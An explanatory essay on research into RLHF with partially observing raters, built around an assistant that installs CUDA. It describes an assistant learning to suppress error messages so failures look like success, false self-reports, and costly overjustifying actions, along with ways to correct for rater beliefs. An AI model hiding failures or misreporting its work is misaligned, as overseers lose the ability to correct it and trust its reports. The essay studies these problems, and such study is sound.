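The feeding robot's rater had information that its reward model lacked, but when an assistant installs software on someone's computer, the rater is usually the one who knows less. The assistant types commands, and the rater reads only the log they leave. In a paper at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, Lang and colleagues proved that when the rater's limited view leads ordinary RLHF to the wrong policy, that policy does at least one of two things compared with the best policy: it makes raters overestimate its work more, or it gives up real value so that they underestimate its work less.

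In the main example, the assistant first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which always works. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and the log normally records either outcome. But the assistant can add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. If the attempt then fails, the log contains only the drivers' success message, as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

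Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because the user would rather know about it. The numbers below use r = 1, as in the main experiments.

### What a silent log is worth

Write h for a history, the full sequence of states in one attempt, and O(h) for the log it leaves. After reading a log o, the rater holds a belief B(h | o), which assigns a probability to each history that might have produced it. Lang and colleagues allow any probabilities that add up to 1, so the rater need not be a good reasoner. The return that the rater attributes to a history is the average over everything the rater thinks may have happened:

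$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid O(h))\; G(h')$$

In the example, only a log that goes silent after the drivers leaves the rater unsure of the return. Let b be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. The apparent return is then

$$(1-b)\cdot 1 + b\,(-4-r) = 1 - b(5+r)$$

With b = 0.5 this comes to −2:

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return G | Apparent return G_obs |
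|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The rater chooses between two histories by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their apparent returns rather than their true ones. The general formula also multiplies returns by a factor for how consistently the rater chooses, but here that factor is 1. The rater prefers the hidden failure to the logged one 88% of the time, because its apparent return is 2 higher. A rater with full information would prefer it 27% of the time, because its true return is 1 lower.

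The reward model receives the full history, so it could distinguish a hidden failure from a decision to stop, but standard fitting assumes that the rater had the same information. With unlimited comparisons, the choice frequencies determine the difference in apparent return between any two histories, so the fitted returns equal G_obs plus a constant that doesn't affect decisions. This requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given history always produces the same log. If chance affected the log, each frequency would be an average over several logs, and reversing the formula would no longer give G_obs.

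### When hiding pays

A policy's true value J is its average return, and its apparent value J_obs is the average return that the rater would attribute to it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}[G(h)], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(h)]$$

Reinforcement learning on the fitted returns maximizes J_obs. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that hides errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 and an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The three policies compare as follows:

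| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The best policy tries CUDA and logs any error, but training selects the one that hides errors.

More suspicion would change this. Hiding and logging differ only when the installation fails. The rater then values the logged error at −4 and the silent log at 1 − b(5 + r), so hiding pays as long as

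$$1 - b(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who thinks 80% of silent logs conceal a failure still rewards hiding, because the harmless explanation is much better than a visible failure. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%, because the rater marks down a suspected hidden failure more heavily. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success.

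Lang and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories. As they varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how suspicious real raters are.

### Two definitions and a theorem

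For a single history, the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ are

$$E^+(h) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)), \qquad E^-(h) = \max(0,\; G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h))$$

A bar over the letter marks the average over the histories a policy produces. In the example, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3. Half the hiding policy's attempts end in a hidden failure, so its average overestimation error is 1.5.

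Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behavior by comparing a policy π with a reference policy, for which they use the truly best one. *Deceptive inflation* means that raters overestimate π more and that π looks better:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*Overjustification* means that raters underestimate π less and that π is worse:

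$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Walking through the living room with a broom just so his parents see him working is overjustification. The detour takes time and interrupts their television watching, but it gives them accurate information.

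The theorem assumes deterministic observations, unlimited comparisons, a policy with access to the full state, and training that finds a policy π̂ with the highest apparent value. If π̂ is not truly best and a truly best policy π\* does not look best, then π̂ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*.

The proof takes a few lines. A rater cannot both overestimate and underestimate the same history, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's histories gives

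$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

π̂ looks better than π\* but is worse, so the left side is larger for π̂. The right side must then be larger too, so π̂ must have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both. Looking better with a higher overestimation error is deceptive inflation, and being worse with a lower underestimation error is overjustification.

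Little of this depends on reward models. Emmons told Filan that he expected the same tension in any process that maximizes how good people believe the outcome to be. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. However, the theorem sets no minimum size for the errors, so a policy that inflated its apparent value by a thousandth of a point would satisfy the definition just as the installer does.

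### What the definitions count as deception

Like the false grasp, deceptive inflation requires no intention to mislead. Emmons thinks the definition best matches the ordinary meaning of "deception" when optimization produced the policy. Few people would call it deception if a robot opened a refrigerator and a confused observer concluded that it had cleaned the house. The word fits better if raters reward robots for opening refrigerators and training makes the behavior common.

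The choice of reference policy matters more. An assistant that does nothing leaves people ignorant of many things it could have told them, such as the names on page 79 of a phone book, but calling this deceptive would be odd. Counting only errors about the return excludes facts that don't matter to the user. Comparing with the best policy also excludes errors that even the best policy would cause. Filan pointed out that if the best policy happens to inform people unusually well, a policy that merely informs them less may count as deceptive. The researchers considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but dropped the idea because the choice changes the definition's meaning so much.

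A policy can also hide things it did not cause. In one of the paper's examples, chance decides whether an episode starts in a bad state or a good one, and the two look the same to the rater. From the bad start, the policy can take a detour that earns a little extra reward but reveals how the episode began. Suppose the bad start gives a reward of −10, the good start gives 1, and the detour adds 0.9. With the detour, the return is −9.1, and the rater knows it. Without the detour, the return is −10, but a rater who considers both starts equally likely estimates it at −4.5. Training therefore favors skipping the detour, which hides the bad start but loses 0.9 in reward.

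A policy that looks better than it is can still be a good choice. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best available action produces the same observation as a more valuable outcome that the policy cannot reliably reach. Raters therefore overestimate the action, but it is still the right one for training to select. An engineer who finds that raters overestimate a policy still has to check whether a better policy was available.

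### Raters who are too suspicious

Suspicion above the threshold stops the installer from hiding errors, but it can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that trying is not worth the risk, and the rater believes that 90% of silent logs conceal a failure:

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
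| Try CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The assistant should stop, but stopping leaves a silent log, and the rater takes silence as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore selects the policy that tries to install CUDA and logs the likely error, which at least shows the rater that it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification because, relative to the best policy, the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true value falls by 3.5.

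Changing how suspicious the rater is of silent logs cannot fix this case. An assistant that tries to install CUDA and hides errors leaves either the same log as one that stops or a log that shows a success. As long as CUDA sometimes installs, this assistant therefore looks better than one that stops, whatever the rater believes about silent logs. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but ordinary RLHF never selects it.

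In the paper's other main example, a log without errors is a good sign. The assistant installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as skipping it. A `--verbose` flag makes the installer print a long report, which proves success but annoys the user. Counting only rewards after Python is installed, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r, where r is the penalty for annoying the user, and a failure −1.

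Let t be the rater's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success when the log contains nothing about NumPy. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the values are:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at t = 0.1 | Apparent value at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

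A distrustful rater gives little credit for a silent log, so training selects verbose logging and the user puts up with the long report. A trusting rater gives nearly full credit for silence, so training selects a policy that never installs NumPy. Stopping has an apparent value of 5t and verbose logging p(5 − r) − (1 − p), so training switches between them where these are equal:

$$t = \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

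This gives 0.3 for the numbers in the table. Training does not select default logging, the policy the user wants, on either side of the threshold. Default logging produces both silent logs and error logs, while stopping produces only silent logs, which the rater prefers.

Changing how raters choose would not help as long as their choices depend only on what they see. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider three actions. One always leads to outcome A, another always leads to B, and the third usually leads to C but occasionally to A. The rater cannot distinguish B from C, so any reward fitted to the rater's choices gives both the same score. If that score is higher than A's, the action that leads to B scores highest because it never produces A. If it is lower, the action that leads to A scores highest. The third action can at most tie, even when C is by far the best outcome.

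The NumPy example also shows that the formal definition of overjustification covers more than the name suggests. With t = 0.9, the assistant that never installs NumPy commits deceptive inflation, since raters credit it with work it didn't do. The paper's table of results marks it as overjustification too, although it hasn't justified anything to anyone. It meets the definition because its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than with default logging. The error is 0, compared with 0.25 for default logging, because the assistant has no quiet successes for the rater to underestimate.

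In the experiments on this example, the learned policy matched the theory's prediction except in four settings, where it used verbose logging instead of stopping. Lang and colleagues don't explain the exceptions, but the form of their reward model is a likely reason. It assigned one number to each state and added them up, so installing Python had to contribute the same amount whatever came next. But an evaluator who sees no output after Python is installed gives credit for a possible NumPy installation, while one who sees an error does not. No set of numbers fits both cases, and the compromise undervalues stopping. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the reward model can score every history separately.

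### Raters who look beyond the log

The preference formula assumes that raters average over what may have happened and compare the averages. Real people might instead punish any uncertainty or overlook it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic but call it optimistic, since they expect real raters to cause problems at least as serious. Emmons agreed with Filan that it is generous to the method. If a rater's mistakes follow a known formula exactly, the choice frequencies reveal which outcome the rater prefers and how strongly, yet the failures occur even with this information.

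*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters also take into account what they think the agent is capable of, beyond what happened in the clip. Its example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the cliff. A rater who expects expert driving prefers the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference can go over the edge if it drives less than expertly.

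Their formula replaces the reward of each step with its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the imagined agent would achieve on average from the same position. The preferences it predicts therefore depend on which agent the rater imagines. In simulations, training usually worked best when the rater's picture of the agent was close to what the agent could learn to do, and assuming a perfect agent often gave worse results. In a human study, priming people about an agent's capabilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount.

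This shows that two people can watch the same behavior and choose differently because of what they have heard about the agent. It does not directly test the installer model, because those participants were uncertain about the agent's abilities, not about hidden events. If what people hear about an agent also affects how they interpret a log that shows no errors, describing the assistant as highly reliable could lower a rater's suspicion from 90% to 70%, which would be enough to give the assistant an incentive to hide errors.

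The belief is also an idealization, since nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every history that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues suggest that it would be more realistic to model people's expectations about a few features they care about, such as whether CUDA works. These expectations are hard to measure outside a set task. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) cites this as a reason that methods that model evaluators' beliefs are difficult to apply to open-ended work.

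### A rater who knows the policy

B is fixed in the model, so the rater draws the same conclusion from a silent log whether the assistant never hides errors or always does. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between true and apparent value would disappear if the rater knew the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasoned perfectly.

Suppose the rater knows that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides errors. A silent log then means that the installation failed, so the rater correctly values it at −5. The apparent value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which equals the true value. If the rater instead knows that the assistant always stops after the drivers, the rater correctly values the same log at 1.

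Such a rater can still be wrong about individual histories. If an assistant stops half the time and otherwise tries CUDA with errors hidden, a quarter of all episodes are hidden failures and half are stops. A third of the silent logs therefore come from failures, and the rater values each silent log at −1, which is 4 too high for a hidden failure and 2 too low for a stop. Since stops are twice as common, the errors average to zero. They cancel in general because a perfect reasoner's beliefs, averaged over everything the policy might show them, match how often each history occurs. Even a rater who saw nothing could give the correct average by working out what the policy would achieve.

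This does not mean that raters need only study the policy once. If a reward model learns the score of −1 from the mixed assistant and training then continues without new labels, the three policies look like this:

| Policy | True value | Value under the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 5 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 |

Training teaches the assistant to hide errors every time. The labels were correct on average for the old policy but are wrong for the new one. A rater who noticed the change would value silent logs at −5, and new labels would then make logging errors look better than hiding them. But an assistant that logs every error produces no silent logs, so the rater has no evidence to stay suspicious of them. If suspicion drops below 5/6, hiding errors will look better again.

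Filan described this as a problem of finding an equilibrium. If the rater strongly suspects deception, the assistant learns to keep proving that it isn't deceiving them, but if the rater hardly suspects it, the assistant learns to deceive. The rater's belief is accurate only if the policy it produces matches it. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered raters who choose their belief strategically to get better behavior, but their paper analyzes only the policy that a given belief leads to. The cases of the unlikely CUDA installation and the quiet NumPy installer show that there may be no fixed belief that leads to the best policy.

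Experiments in economics suggest that people tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players with unfavorable information tended to withhold it, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, which raters rarely get. If raters behave like these recipients, deceptive inflation should be the more common failure for tasks like the CUDA installation, though laboratory players are not software users.

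Emmons agreed with Filan that overjustification can be seen as a tax on caution. The user puts up with verbose reports and unnecessary demonstrations, but is less likely to overestimate the assistant. Given a choice between the two errors, a user may well prefer overjustification, particularly while still learning what the assistant does when nobody is watching.

### What the assistant says about its own work

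In the installer model, the log depends only on the state of the computer. The assistant can suppress an error message, but it can't write "CUDA installed successfully" when the installation has failed. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out such false statements. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures the owner that the assets are growing when they are not.

One could extend the model by treating each statement as part of the state, so that the rater observes it along with the log. The theorem would still apply, because its proof doesn't depend on what the observations contain. But a policy could look good more easily, because hiding an error can at best make a failure look like a decision to stop, while a false report of success can make it look like a working installation. With the numbers above, a rater who believed the report would value the failure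 at 11 instead of −2.

How much this matters depends on how much raters believe what they read. They have some reason to believe it, because an assistant that knows the state can tell them things that no log contains. Training can weaken that reason. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of cases in which a language model made an explicitly positive claim without knowing the truth rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% after.

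## Correcting for what the rater cannot see

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the software installer's rater saw everything that happened on the computer. A trainer who knows what the rater saw, and what they concluded from it, can learn more from the same choices. In the CUDA example, suppose the rater sees a silent log and considers a hidden failure and a decision to stop equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so the rater's choices reveal that they value a silent log at −2. Ordinary RLHF gives both histories a return of −2. The better-informed trainer correctly concludes only that the two returns average −2.

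But 0 and −4 also average −2, and so do −10 and 6. Lang and colleagues worked out how much uncertainty of this kind remains when the trainer knows the rater's beliefs exactly.

### Changes that no feedback can detect

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The rater's choices then determine the return function except for an added constant, which never affects decisions, and a set of possible changes called the *ambiguity*. A change belongs to the ambiguity if changing the rewards of individual states can produce it and it leaves the average value of every log the same under the rater's beliefs. Such a change would not alter any of the rater's choices, so more comparisons cannot rule it out.

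The same statement in matrix form starts with a table B, which has a row for each log and a column for each history. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives to that history after reading that log. Multiplying B by the list of true returns G gives the value of each log to the rater. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every list of returns that B turns into zeros. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards of the states in each history, and its image, im Γ, contains every list of returns that some choice of rewards can produce. A return function G̃ explains the rater's choices perfectly if and only if

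$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

where c is a constant. The ambiguity is the overlap of ker B and im Γ.

Three histories from the CUDA example are enough to show the problem. CUDA installs with normal logging, or it installs with error messages suppressed, or it fails and the log records the error. The two successes leave the same log, because there was no error to suppress. Suppose a rater who reads that log considers them equally likely. The top row of B below is for the success log and the bottom row for the error log:

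$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}11\\11\\-4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}11\\-4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\21\\-4\end{pmatrix}$$

The true returns are on the left. The false return function on the right makes a success worth 1 with normal logging and 21 with suppression. Both give the logs the same values, so both predict the same choices. Their difference, (−10, 10, 0), is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because the model treats the two kinds of success as separate states that can each have any reward.

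If CUDA installs half the time, logging errors has a true value of 3.5 and hiding them has a true value of 3. Under the false return function, the values are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 for logging and 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 for hiding. Training would therefore teach the assistant the wrong policy, hiding errors, even though the trainer had modeled the rater perfectly. The false return of 21 could also be arbitrarily higher, because the feedback does not limit it.

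### Why the NumPy example has a unique answer

When two histories produce the same log, B averages their returns, which loses some information. Recovering it depends on returns lying in im Γ, which means they are sums of rewards for states that also occur in other histories.

In the NumPy example, the rater confuses only a quiet success with a decision to stop after Python. The trainer can work out the value of stopping from three other histories, each of which leaves a log of its own:

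$$G(\text{stop after Python}) = G(\text{Python, then NumPy fails}) - G(\text{NumPy fails without Python}) + G(\text{do nothing})$$

The penalty for the failure cancels, leaving the value of installing Python and then stopping. Suppose the rater's trust is 0.9, meaning they see a 90% chance of a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. Their choices show that this log is worth 4.5 more than stopping. All of that extra value comes from the 90% chance, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than stopping, which is the true figure. The calculation fails only if the rater's trust is exactly 0, because they then never credit the assistant with a quiet success and their choices don't depend on its value.

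The CUDA example has no such equation for the two kinds of success, because each success state occurs in only one history. This is the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues demonstrate. Their belief matrix implies another, which comes from silence in the log. The equation for stopping needs the value of doing nothing, but the log is empty both when the assistant does nothing and when it skips the drivers, tries CUDA and hides the failure. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log and of one that shows nothing after the drivers. The rater's averages for the two logs therefore give the hidden failure the same weight, and the second average gives the trainer no new information. If the rater were more suspicious of one log than of the other, the trainer could solve for both values.

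Noisy observations can be easier to correct for than observations that are identical across different histories. Suppose each history produces a range of noisy observations, as a bad camera would, and the rater reasons by Bayes' rule without ruling out any history. Each observation then gives the trainer a different weighted average of the returns, and with enough different averages the trainer can solve for every return. Lang and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions even if the trainer doesn't know which observation the rater received. It fails if the averages don't contain enough independent information to determine every return, for instance if one history produces the same distribution of observations as a mixture of two others.

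### The correction on simulated raters

To test the correction, Lang and colleagues changed one step of the fitting. Ordinary fitting predicts a choice from the returns of the two histories. The corrected version first averages the returns under the rater's beliefs and predicts the choice from the averages. The rater was a program whose beliefs and choice probabilities the software knew exactly, and the penalty r was 1:

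| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected fitting | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs 50% of the time, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Log errors |
| CUDA installs 10% of the time, suspicion 0.9 | Tries CUDA and logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy installs 50% of the time, trust 0.9 | Stops after Python | Uses default logging | Use default logging |
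| NumPy installs 50% of the time, trust 0.1 | Uses verbose logging | Uses default logging | Use default logging |

The correction led to the best policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first setting to the remaining ambiguity. The second setting has the same ambiguity, and they consider its success luck. In each setting, all ten training runs ended with the same policy, so the luck probably lay in which of the equally good answers this fitting procedure settles on, not in chance differences between runs. The theory predicts only the two NumPy successes.

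The corrected assistant doesn't look better to its rater. In the second setting, the rater still undervalues the decision to stop by 5.4 on average, but training no longer penalizes the assistant for this error.

Applying the correction where ambiguity remains could produce a worse policy than ordinary RLHF, as some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly do in one of the paper's examples. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that act cautiously when several return functions fit. Caution alone would not settle the CUDA example, because the false value of a logged success can fall as far as the false value of a suppressed one rises, so every policy that tries CUDA looks terrible under some return function that fits. An algorithm would also need some limit on which rewards are plausible.

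### Slightly wrong beliefs

A trainer would at best know B approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that the correct B leaves no ambiguity. If ρ is the size of the error in B, and is small enough, then

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \;\le\; \rho\,\|G\|\; XY\,(12\,XY^2 + 1)$$

The double bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers. Y measures how much the rater's beliefs can enlarge such a list, and X measures how much undoing the effect of those beliefs can enlarge it. X is large when very different return functions would lead to almost the same feedback. The same limit applies to the error in any policy's inferred value.

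In the NumPy example, misjudging the rater's trust can make training select the wrong policy. A rater with trust t values a log without NumPy messages at 5t more than stopping. If the trainer assumes a trust of t′, they infer that a quiet success is worth 5t/t′. With a true trust of 0.9 and an assumed trust of 0.8, the inferred value is 5.6 instead of 5, and training still selects default logging. With a true trust of 0.1 and an assumed trust of 0.2, the inferred value is 2.5. Default logging then seems to be worth 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.75, less than the 1.5 for verbose logging, so training selects verbose logging, which is the wrong policy. The trainer's estimate of trust is off by 0.1 in both cases, but the error distorts the inferred value more in the second case because the trainer divides by a smaller number.

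### Beliefs about features

Real raters do not hold beliefs as detailed as B. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole. Each behavior has some true amount λ of every feature, and the rater believes it has some amount ε. With R for how much the rater likes or dislikes each feature, the true return and the rater's feedback are

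$$G(h) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(h)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

where ω runs over the features. The trainer knows λ and ε, finds the values R that explain the feedback, and uses them to compute the true returns. For simplicity, the main theory lets the rater state the value of each observation directly instead of choosing between two.

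This also covers raters who can see everything but misunderstand it. Suppose someone evaluates blocks of code, and valid code is worth 5 to them and a vulnerability −10. They overlook the vulnerability in one valid block and give it 5 instead of −5. If they notice no vulnerability in the other blocks either, their feedback doesn't show how much they dislike vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits equally well. But if they also evaluate a valid block whose vulnerability they do notice, they give it −5. The trainer can then infer the −10 and correct the score of the block they misjudged.

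The trainer must know about the overlooked vulnerability, because λ must contain it, and must also know that the evaluator missed it, though the evaluator never has to find out. In general, adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists the evaluator believes must be able to reproduce the true feature list of every possible behavior. When this condition holds, the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

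Nobody has a complete list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A substitute model *covers* the true model if, whatever the rater's values are, some setting of the substitute's values gives both the correct returns and the correct feedback. They prove that if a substitute covers the true model and leaves no ambiguity, a trainer can infer the correct returns without knowing which features the rater uses. These two conditions conflict somewhat. Adding features makes the substitute more likely to cover the true model, but a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

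Their detailed example is based on the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. A hand and a button occupy squares of a two-by-two grid, and the rater watches from below, unable to see how high either one is. The rater can see when the hand presses but may not be able to tell whether it is on the button's square. The rater doesn't care which way round the scene is, but the trainer's model treats all 16 arrangements as different. This model covers the rater's but leaves the rewards ambiguous. It could reward pressing with the hand next to the button in one arrangement and penalize it equally in the upside-down arrangement. The two arrangements look the same from below, so the errors cancel. The ambiguity disappears if the trainer also assumes that rotated and mirrored arrangements have equal rewards and that only pressing can earn any reward.

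For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and also using such a model to estimate what the rater believes. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which use a linear map to translate a language model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret. If a linear map also converts the network's features into the rater's, both for the rater's beliefs and for what really happened, then the network's model covers the rater's.

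A substitute is useful only if it is easier to specify than the values it is supposed to reveal. Lang and Forré point out that a model whose only feature is "goodness" can always represent the true returns and the feedback, but anyone who could specify that feature would already know the return function. They present their practical proposal as preliminary and hope it will inspire experiments. The evidence for covering therefore consists of proofs and worked examples, and the evidence for correcting a rater's beliefs in training consists of the four settings with simulated raters.

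### Beliefs that one video can change

These corrections depend on modeling a stable belief. Dandekar and colleagues studied how beliefs about an agent's abilities affect feedback by randomly assigning 259 people to three groups and having them judge a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. In each pair, the car followed the same route for the same time, but in one clip it drove faster and left less room for error, while in the other it drove more cautiously.

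The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, which left 46 participants in each. They used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and averaged them for each person:

| Groups compared | p-value after correction for multiple comparisons |
|---|---|
| Crash video and safe-driving video | 0.015 |
| Crash video and no video | 0.229 |
| Safe-driving video and no video | 0.847 |

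People who had watched the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the safe driving. The researchers call the difference small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group was more cautious than a random person from the safe-driving group about two times out of three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video, so the study shows that opposite impressions lead to different preferences, but not that either video alone changes them.

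The filtering makes it hard to apply the result to raters in general. It removed 113 of the 259 participants before balancing, and it dropped the less confident answers because the researchers thought these often came from people who weren't paying attention. But a rater who reads a silent log has good reason to be unsure, and a belief model would have to explain answers like theirs.

The result still makes belief models harder to specify, because a rater's beliefs depend on what they have already seen the agent do. A trainer would need a different B for each rater, and would have to update it as raters watched more clips. The formula that links beliefs to choices may also be wrong. If people judge actions by what they expect the agent to do next, as Dandekar and colleagues propose, a rater could prefer the cautious car because they dislike risk or because they think the car drives badly.

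Learning the rater's beliefs from the same choices does not solve this. Lang and colleagues, citing Mindermann and Armstrong, note that without further assumptions, a trainer cannot learn from a person's choices both what the person values and how they choose. The CUDA rater values a silent log at 1 − b(5 + r), where b is their suspicion and r is the penalty for hiding a failure. This value is −2 when b is 0.5 and r is 1, and also when b is 0.3 and r is 5. The rater makes the same choices in both cases, although they mind hidden failures far more in the second.

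A trainer can try to make raters' beliefs accurate instead of modeling them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limits and regularly showing them what the current policy does. In their gridworld simulation, an agent that never moved at random earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated rater correctly assumed this, but only 3.49 when the rater assumed that it moved at random 10% of the time. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, misjudging the value of an action by δ lowers the trained policy's return by at most δ/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and when it is 0.9, the limit is ten times δ.

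Showing raters how the policy behaves takes little work, because the trainer only has to run it and record the results. The recordings have to be representative, since a trainer who left out the crashes would be manipulating the raters. For the installer, the recordings would also have to show what happened on the computer. A rater who saw only a hundred silent logs would have no reason to become more or less suspicious.

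### Paying for informed judgments

Both remaining alternatives that Lang and colleagues suggest are meant to get around the rater's beliefs. One is to buy a few judgments from people who see everything and combine them with many cheap ones from people who see only the log. Lang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Mallen and Belrose on how to balance the quantity and quality of labels.

An informed judgment adds a row to B that gives the true history a probability of 1, so it can remove ambiguity directly. In the CUDA example, two kinds of informed comparison would be enough: a success with normal logging against one with suppression, and a hidden failure against a logged one. A hundred comparisons of each kind would give estimates of the differences in return with a typical error of about 0.2. If inspecting the computers took ten minutes per comparison, the 200 comparisons would require about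 33 hours.

The trainer must keep informed and uninformed judgments separate. Uninformed raters with a suspicion of 0.5 prefer a hidden failure to a logged one 88% of the time, while informed raters prefer it 27% of the time. If a trainer pooled 1,000 uninformed judgments with 100 informed ones and fitted them in the ordinary way, the hidden failure would win about 83% of the comparisons. It would take roughly 1,650 informed judgments, instead of 100, to bring that share down to half. Fitting each kind with its own row of B avoids this problem, but the trainer then again needs to know what the uninformed raters believe. The trainer could also discard the uninformed judgments wherever the log is ambiguous, but would then need to buy more informed ones.

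The harder problem is deciding which judgments to buy. The two comparisons above are easy to find because the example has only eight histories. In a real task, the costly judgments have to cover the failures that the cheap ones miss, and the trainer may not know what those are. After the budget has run out, training can also produce new ways of hiding failures. Even an evaluator with access to everything may not understand it, like the one who overlooked the vulnerability with the whole program on the screen. Extra cameras and sensors likewise give evaluators more information without ensuring that they understand it.

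### Questioning the system

The other option is to let raters question the assistant about whatever matters to them. A rater who sees a log with no output could ask whether CUDA works. Each question takes a few seconds, and if the answers were reliable, the rater would be almost as well informed as someone who had inspected the computer. The trainer would not need to model the rater's beliefs about the log.

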